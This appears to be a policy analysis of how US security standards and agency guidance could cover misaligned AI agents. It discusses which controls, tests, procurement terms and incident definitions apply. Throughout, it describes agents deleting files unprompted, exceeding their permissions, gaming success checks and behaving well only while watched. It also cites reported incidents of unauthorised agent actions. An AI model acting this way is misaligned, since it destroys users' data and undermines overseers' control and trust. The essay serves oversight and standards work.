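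Anthropic found that explicitly permitting a model to cheat in certain training tasks reduced its misalignment elsewhere, apparently because the model learned to treat cheating as an exception. A developer that had recorded the problem only as an unauthorised action would probably not think of that remedy.

A company that rents its model can remove the assistant's permission to delete files, which solves the problem completely if the assistant doesn't need to delete anything. If tidying the drive is part of the assistant's job, the company has to stop using it for that, approve each deletion, or trust the developer's repair. A company that trusts the repair is still relying on a diagnosis of the cause, even if somebody else made it.

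### Which clauses can ignore the cause

The cause-agnostic argument holds for part of a standard. Its second premise is too simple, because standards and guidance also cover how organisations should test agents, choose suppliers and investigate incidents, which involves asking why an agent might fail. The table sorts the main kinds of clause by whether the argument holds for them.

| Clause | Can it ignore the cause? | Reason or condition |
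|---|---|---|
| Permissions and isolation | Yes | They restrict what the agent can do, whatever it is trying to do |
| Logging | Yes | The agent must not be able to alter the log |
| Restoring data | Yes | It works for deleted or altered files, not for disclosed secrets |
| Human approval | Mostly | The reviewer needs information that doesn't come only from the agent |
| Restoring an earlier version of the agent | No | It helps only if the fault arrived after that version |
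| AI reviewers | No | The reviewer may share the agent's fault |
| Evaluation | No | Tests for hijacking don't measure what an agent does unprompted |
| Supplier assurance | No | A genuine, unaltered model can still be misaligned |
| Incident analysis | No | The right repair depends on what went wrong |

The clauses that don't depend on why an agent misbehaves are also the easiest to adopt soon. Li and colleagues call deterministic controls and human confirmation the most mature defences, already in wide use. Riggs and colleagues found broad agreement among the replies to CAISI that fundamental security practices remain relevant to agents but need adapting. A standards body could require narrow permissions, protected logs and tested backups now, while researchers still disagree about how common misalignment is.

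But a standard with only these clauses would omit much of what a company needs. In its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum accepts that conventional controls can govern an agent's tools and surroundings, but considers traditional security approaches insufficient for the full range of problems agents present.

In their May guidance, the agencies already recommend a suitable method for analyzing incidents, Causal Analysis using System Theory, which looks for causes across the whole system instead of stopping at the component that failed. An investigator of the lost contracts would examine the hidden text in the inbox, the wording of the employee's request, the storage limit, the delete permission and the model's choice of method. The investigator has to include misalignment among the possible explanations but doesn't have to decide in advance whether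 it is real.

A standard could most easily leave out misalignment by accident in its clause on supplier assurance. The agencies advise organisations to verify that third-party components are up to date and come from trusted sources, and to consult guidance on software bills of materials, which list what a product contains. They also want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. These checks help against tampering and counterfeit tools, but an assistant that has deleted the largest folder on every full drive since its release would pass all of them. To cover that case, the clause would also have to require the supplier to disclose how the model behaved in tests without an attacker, and to tell customers when it discovers a harmful tendency after the sale.

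## Using security standards to advance misalignment concerns

No published standard appears to require suppliers to disclose how their models behave when nobody is attacking them. Advocates of such a rule would have to persuade standards writers to adopt it, and companies might still treat it as only advice. The strategy has four steps: advocates comment on an agency's plans, the agency names misalignment as a risk, the agency turns that risk into a control or a test, and buyers, insurers and courts start using it.

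These steps don't have to happen in strict order. CAISI named misaligned objectives in its January 2026 request, before anyone had replied, so commenters could start with definitions and controls. But each step can fail. To illustrate with invented odds, if each step had an even chance of succeeding once the previous one had, the whole strategy would work about 1 time in 16. Even a small chance of changing a widely used standard may be worth the effort, though, because a comment takes only days or weeks to write.

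### How voluntary advice becomes hard to ignore

The last step matters most, because NIST can't order a company to do anything. Wallsten and Lam of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, argue that "voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect". They expect a NIST standard on agents to become the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and government buyers and insurers to copy it into their requirements.

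Suppose the contracts company's AI office assistant deletes a client's signed contract, and the client sues for negligence. The court has to decide whether the company took reasonable care. If a NIST standard says that a person should approve such deletions, the client's lawyer can ask why nobody did. But if the standard covers only hijacking and the company followed all of it, the company can argue that it met the accepted level of care, even though it never checked what the assistant does unprompted. For someone worried about misalignment, a widely adopted standard that leaves it out could therefore be worse than no standard.

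Procurement is more direct, because a buyer can write a requirement into a contract and refuse to sign without it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop wanted stronger contract terms on vendors' responsibilities and customer notification of incidents. A well-drafted term could require a supplier that learns an agent has deleted a single folder to warn every customer who uses the same model.

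Insurance is less certain. An insurer could ask about agents on its application form and charge careless companies more. But The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) cites a wave of insurance exclusions as evidence that existing rules don't deal with agents' behaviour. An insurer that refuses to cover losses from AI has little reason to ask how a company tests its AI, unless the company can buy the cover back by showing that it follows a standard.

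These are all predictions. Wallsten and Lam cite no lawsuit or insurance policy that relies on a NIST text about agents, though there has been little time for one to appear. The programme NIST launched in February doesn't oblige anyone to do anything, so Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* goes too far when it claims that the programme turns the risk from agents into "a regulatory compliance obligation". The article later describes NIST's likely output as de facto standards without legal force.

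### What the replies to CAISI asked for

Wallsten and Lam count over 80 "substantive" replies to CAISI's request. The official total is probably much higher, because Amazon's reply is number 532 in the government's docket, though a docket can also contain documents other than comments. The abstract of NIST's summary gives no total.

Wallsten and Lam mostly describe replies about hijacking, identity or permissions, and they report a consensus that indirect prompt injection is the greatest threat. Many companies want each agent to have its own verifiable identity, and several are promoting their own designs. Okta, which sells identity software, wants agents to be "first-class digital identities", and GoDaddy proposes an agent naming service based on internet domains. Other companies, including Booz Allen, Palo Alto Networks and Red Hat, recommend least privilege, isolation and supervision while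 the agent runs.

None of Wallsten and Lam's ten main findings is about misalignment. The closest is a clause in the tenth reporting that Anthropic and Microsoft think the official definition of an incident doesn't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Another finding, on human oversight, includes Docusign's scenario of a $1 million contract renewal that goes through without a checkpoint. That could happen without an attacker, but it doesn't depend on what the agent was trying to do, and Docusign's remedy is human approval.

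Wallsten and Lam chose the filings they found noteworthy, and their list of about 70 filers leaves out the Future of Life Institute (2026), which described the "synthetic insider threat", and the Center for a New American Security. Both take misalignment seriously, so the review probably understates the interest in it. The table lists the replies that come closest to the subject.

| Filer | What it raises | Is this misalignment? |
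|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | An agent with legitimate access pursues its own objectives from inside | Yes, by name |
| Anthropic | An authorised agent does harm that existing categories don't fit | Yes, though its cases are mostly about bad methods, not hidden aims |
| Center for a New American Security | Alignment is essential alongside checks by ordinary code | Yes |
| Microsoft | The definition of an incident doesn't fit an authorised agent that causes harm | Partly; the cause could also be a mistake |
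| The Box Commons | A technically secure agent can still cause catastrophic harm | Partly; it calls the subject "behavioral safety" |
| Princeton researchers | Agents are too unreliable for critical infrastructure | Mostly a reliability argument |
| AI Policy Network | NIST should support a database of AI vulnerabilities and an extension of MITRE ATLAS | Not necessarily; either could serve both concerns |

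The AI Policy Network's proposals are hard to sort. Lockheed Martin, a weapons manufacturer, made similar ones, and a database of AI vulnerabilities could include a model's tendency to delete large folders, or it could include only the prompts that attackers use. The database would help with misalignment only if its operators accept reports of faults that occur without an attacker.

NIST published its summary of the replies as AI 800-5 in spring 2026. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports in its abstract that commenters widely regarded security concerns as a barrier to adopting agents. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards. The abstract doesn't mention uncompromised models, specification gaming or misaligned objectives. It is only five sentences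 long, so the omission doesn't prove that NIST ignored the replies that raised these problems, but misalignment was not one of the headline findings.

Anyone who wants to raise concerns about misalignment can use the finding on adoption. CAISI had warned in its request that unchecked security risks could "curb adoption of the latest AI innovations", FedScoop reported. A commenter can therefore present misalignment as a reason a bank won't connect an agent to its accounts, without first persuading officials that advanced AI could escape human control.

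### What security agencies can offer

Security agencies have people, procedures and access that a new body would take years to build. In May 2026, CAISI was to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI for cybersecurity threats before their public release, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. Testers who already have an unreleased model and a simulated office can run the same tasks without planting a hostile instruction. If their existing agreement with the developer allows such tests, they wouldn't need a new agreement or a new law, but they would still have to decide what counts as harm.

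Asking for an addition to an existing framework is also easier than asking for a new one. Wallsten and Lam found that building on existing frameworks was the most common position in the replies, with support from Amazon, Microsoft and Hitachi among others. Trade associations want voluntary, risk-based guidance. Many of them would presumably oppose a law on misalignment, but they have less reason to object to another test in a document their members already use.

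There is also some evidence that security work survives a change of government. The Biden administration set up the institute that became CAISI, and the Trump administration renamed it twice but kept it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for adding AI to the government's existing incident response procedures. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for the May workshop, quotes the Action Plan's reasoning that planning is needed in case AI systems "fail", which can happen without an attacker. NIST staff could use that instruction to work on unintended actions without having to defend the word "safety".

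Standards bodies can still drop a brief mention of misalignment, as NIST did from its list of generative AI risks in 2024. A numbered control would probably last longer, because contracts and other documents would refer to it and companies would have built systems to meet it. The third step, turning a named risk into a control or test, is therefore the most important for anyone who wants the concern to last.

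### Harms that a security standard may miss

Opponents of the strategy object that security agencies will count only harm to systems and data. An assistant that recommends a bad supplier, or gradually persuades staff to stop checking its work, may harm neither. The Box Commons, which builds credentials for AI agents and so has a stake in the outcome, calls NIST's framing "dangerously incomplete" and wants behavioural safety to be a separate domain.

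Supporters can answer that security agencies have already gone further. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October, treats a system exceeding its operator's limits as an "SI control incident" even if no data leaks ("SI" is the federal term for AI). According to the National Law Review, the agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical equipment without authorisation, contacts outsiders or makes unauthorised payments.

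The definition also covers "implicit" policies, so an operator doesn't have to foresee every bad act. But the policies have to be the operator's, so an agent that misleads customers because its operator wants more sales does not compromise them. A model that gained great influence with its operator's approval would not cause a control incident either. The definition would therefore be of little use to people whose main worry is that companies will willingly hand too much to AI.

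Security standards can also change too slowly. A timeline in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) shows that 13 years passed between the second and third revisions of NIST's incident manual, while developers release new models every few months. NIST can move faster when it issues advice instead of revising a manual, and the October practices appeared five months after the workshop. They are marked as version 1.0, and the agencies expect new technical solutions to change the details. However, advice is easier to ignore than a control in a catalogue that federal agencies have to use.

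### Urgent attacks and commercial interests

Concern about attacks may also draw attention away from misalignment. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, published *AI and Cybersecurity*. Its highlights cover how attackers and defenders use AI, and both 2026 incidents they describe involved a human attacker. In one, an attacker used several agents to test ways for malware to evade detection. This focus reflects the assessment's subject, not a judgement that misalignment is unimportant. But Congress will find it easier to fund work against hackers than work against models that may take shortcuts.

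Supporters can reply that money spent defending against attacks also pays for safeguards that work whatever causes an agent to misbehave. But it doesn't pay for tests of how agents behave when no one is attacking them, which a team that cares only about hackers has no reason to run. When budgets are tight, those tests are the most likely to be cut.

Another worry is that companies will shape the standard to suit their own products. Wallsten and Lam think ordinary capture is unlikely for now, because the commenters sell many different parts of an agent system and no part is concentrated in a few firms. They see more danger in the process itself, because if NIST chooses one company's design for agent identity, every competitor has to build to it and that company gains a lasting advantage.

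A test for misalignment could have the same effect. The developer whose scenarios became the standard would know them best and could train its model on them. A demanding test could also keep smaller firms out. ACT, which represents app developers, warned CAISI against guidance that assumes a very large company's resources. A small developer may not be able to afford enough realistic trials to show that its assistant rarely misbehaves.

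Developers already have a prominent place in the American work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* reports that "industry-led" standards are a priority of NIST's February programme. ExecutiveGov also reports that members of Task Group 8, part of a NIST-run consortium, gave feedback on the October practices. MeriTalk describes the group as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents, so some of the companies that the practices are meant to restrain may have commented on them before publication.

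Keeping developers out would also be a problem, because they hold most of the records of what agents do in training. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on NIST’s Request for Information* (2026) argue that developers would cooperate more usefully on safety and security if competition law clearly allowed it, and ask NIST to encourage the authorities to create a safe harbour. A safe harbour could help developers compare how their models cheat, but it could also help them agree on an easy test, so outsiders would need to be able to see the results and publish objections.

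### The effect on public debate

Security standards cover how to use an agent safely, but usually not whether a company should build a more capable one or who should decide. If security officers became responsible for misalignment, politicians might conclude that somebody was already dealing with it. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the Hugging Face incident exposed flaws in both AI companies' cybersecurity and the regulatory structures for AI. A security standard could correct the companies' practices without changing the regulatory structures.

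Security work can also restrict who learns about a problem. In the October practices, the agencies invite developers that have met their legal duties to send further details of incidents and near-misses to NIST's centre and to an NSA centre for AI security. The NSA is an intelligence agency, and the public may never learn of near-misses reported to it. The tenth practice is on sharing information publicly, so the agencies don't recommend secrecy, but the National Law Review summarises it as sharing "when and where required".

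Organisations can work on security standards and campaign for broader measures at the same time. The Future of Life Institute organised a public call in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, and it wrote a technical comment for NIST in 2026. A detailed standard could also help campaigners by giving them agreed terms and, if companies reported their results, figures to argue about. Organisations with few staff face a greater risk, because they may spend a year on the wording of a control while legislators settle the larger questions without them.

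### Speculative risk or unreliable product

Some people would object to the whole strategy because they consider misalignment speculative. NIST took a similar position in its 2024 profile. On this view, security officers have enough real attacks to deal with and shouldn't have to plan for AI agents that pursue their own goals.

Events in the summer of 2026 weakened that objection. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. In each, agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, and about half the incidents reached an outside party. He estimates that the number is probably over 80, but that is his own tally, and his company sells security services.

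A sceptic can still point out that the agents were mostly in training or tests, that some had been told to hack, and that Anthropic blamed its incidents mainly on faulty test setups. The incidents show that agents can do serious harm unprompted, but they don't show how often an ordinary AI office assistant would do so, or that any agent has lasting aims it hides from its principals.

A more practical objection is that misalignment is just poor reliability, which engineers already know how to specify. According to Wallsten and Lam, the Princeton researchers argue that critical infrastructure needs agents that are 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, and that today's agents fall short. An assistant that carries out 500 tasks a day would fail about once every two days at the lower figure and about once every 200 days at the higher one. A buyer can put a reliability requirement in a contract without having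 to determine the assistant's goals.

This approach would catch many of the failures that worry alignment researchers, but the result depends on what counts as a failure. An assistant that deletes the largest folder every time a drive fills up is consistent, and if the tester only checks whether the drive is below its limit, it is 100% reliable. The tester has to include the principal's unstated wishes in the definition of success, which is most of the difficulty with specification gaming. A reliability figure is also an average over the situations tested, so it is of little use for detecting an agent that behaves well until it notices that nobody is checking.

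Even so, the two groups could support many of the same clauses. Someone who thinks misalignment is a fantasy can still want suppliers to report how often an agent exceeds its instructions when no attacker is involved, because that is useful to know about any product.

### What changed after the summer of 2026

American agencies were already discussing unintended actions by AI agents before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. The joint guidance of 1 May discussed misalignment, and NIST held its workshop on AI incidents on 14 May. Nelson, lead author of NIST's incident manual, noted in his workshop slides that the working definition of an incident includes cases where an AI system is the "victim or target".

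The January request had described misaligned objectives as something that might threaten security, without saying how often to expect it. By 16 October, the agencies were telling developers to build their controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The National Law Review distinguishes the old definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which the system is the target, from the new definition of a control incident, in which the AI system is the source.

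Some of the practices are procedures based on alignment research. Developers should have people verify the key facts of an incident and cross-check them with models from a different family. They should plant canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm if an agent goes outside its boundary. If an incident happens during training, they should recover in a way that doesn't reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect later. Following the advice on recovery requires understanding how models learn as well as containing them.

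It is harder to show that the summer's incidents caused the change. The introduction to the October practices refers to incidents that "might occur" and doesn't name any that did. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST presented the document as progress on the 2025 Action Plan and said it built on the May workshop and the centre's own experience testing models. The January request is not among these sources, so there is no good evidence that the comments on misalignment produced the new definition either, though Anthropic had asked for something like it.

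The contents do suggest that the summer's events had some influence. The agencies want developers to notify third parties whose systems an agent used to reach its final target, and to revoke any passwords or keys the agent reached. Both steps would have been relevant to the July break-in. Most likely, NIST would have written about AI incidents anyway, and the events gave it a reason to write separately and quickly about agents that nobody had attacked.

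NIST also expanded its plans for ordinary incident response. On 2 November it announced the workshop report in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which covers harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks. MeriTalk reports that NIST intends to set up a community of practitioners and may revise its guidance on logs so that investigators can reconstruct what an agent did. The Part B on unintended actions is still only a possibility. The Australian Signals Directorate had already described the gym booking as goal misalignment in August.

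Much other security guidance still focuses mainly on attackers. After the September order on terminology, the NSA issued an information sheet on the computers that control industrial equipment. The sheet warns about adversaries who use AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. NIST had still not published its control overlays for agents by early December.

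On 3 December, the Mitiga founder complained chiefly that the October practices neglect the victims. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but none of the outside organisations he lists was doing either when it was hit. He also objects that the recommended monitoring leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. His company would benefit if customers monitored more, but he is right about whom the practices are for.
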